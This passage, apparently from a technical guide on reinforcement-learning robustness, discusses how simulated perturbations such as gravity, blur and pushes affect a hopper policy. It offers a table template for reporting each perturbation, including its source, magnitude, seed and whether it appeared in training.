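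The performance figures come from simulation. At the highest perturbation levels, the model kept 95% of its performance under changed gravity but only 33% with blurred images. The blur altered the images by 13%. A change in brightness altered them seven times as much but barely reduced performance, so the size of a change to the input is a poor predictor of its effect on performance.

Researchers can use these measurements to check the scale of the test, but not whether a method improves robustness. For that, they would have to run the robust policy and its ordinary counterpart on the same robot under the same conditions. If they run only the robust policy and it succeeds, the ordinary one might have succeeded too.

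### A template for reporting a robustness claim

A complete description of each perturbation would resolve most of the ambiguities in this section. RobustRLlib specifies each perturbation by seven items: source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule, schedule and seed. An eighth item should record whether training included the perturbation. The table lists these items for one of the hopper tests, a push to the torso.

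| Item | What to state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Where the perturbation enters | Dynamics |
| Factor | What it changes | The force on the torso |
| Mode | How the program produces it | Intermittent pushes of fixed strength |
| Magnitude | Its size, with units | 60 newtons for 12 steps (96 milliseconds) |
| Resampling rule | When the program draws new random values | A random sign, forwards or backwards, for each push |
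| Schedule | When it is active | One push every 250 steps (2 seconds) |
| Seed | How to repeat the random draws | One evaluation seed for all policies, after five training seeds |
| Seen in training? | Same kind, same size, or neither | DR-SAC: neither. RARL: pushes of up to 5 newtons, on the foot |

A published report should give the numeric seed, the score with and without the perturbation, the number of failed runs and a confidence interval.

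The last row has a separate entry for each method because the same push is a different test for each. DR-SAC trained with changes in gravity, body dimensions and motor strength, so a push is a new kind of disturbance. RARL trained with pushes, but this one is at least 12 times as strong as those and hits another part of the body. If RARL did better here, that would show its training extends to larger forces. A good result for DR-SAC would be evidence of broader robustness. The row should also mention any use of the push in tuning. If researchers chose between versions of a method by their scores under the push, it is no longer a held-out test, even if no policy trained with it.
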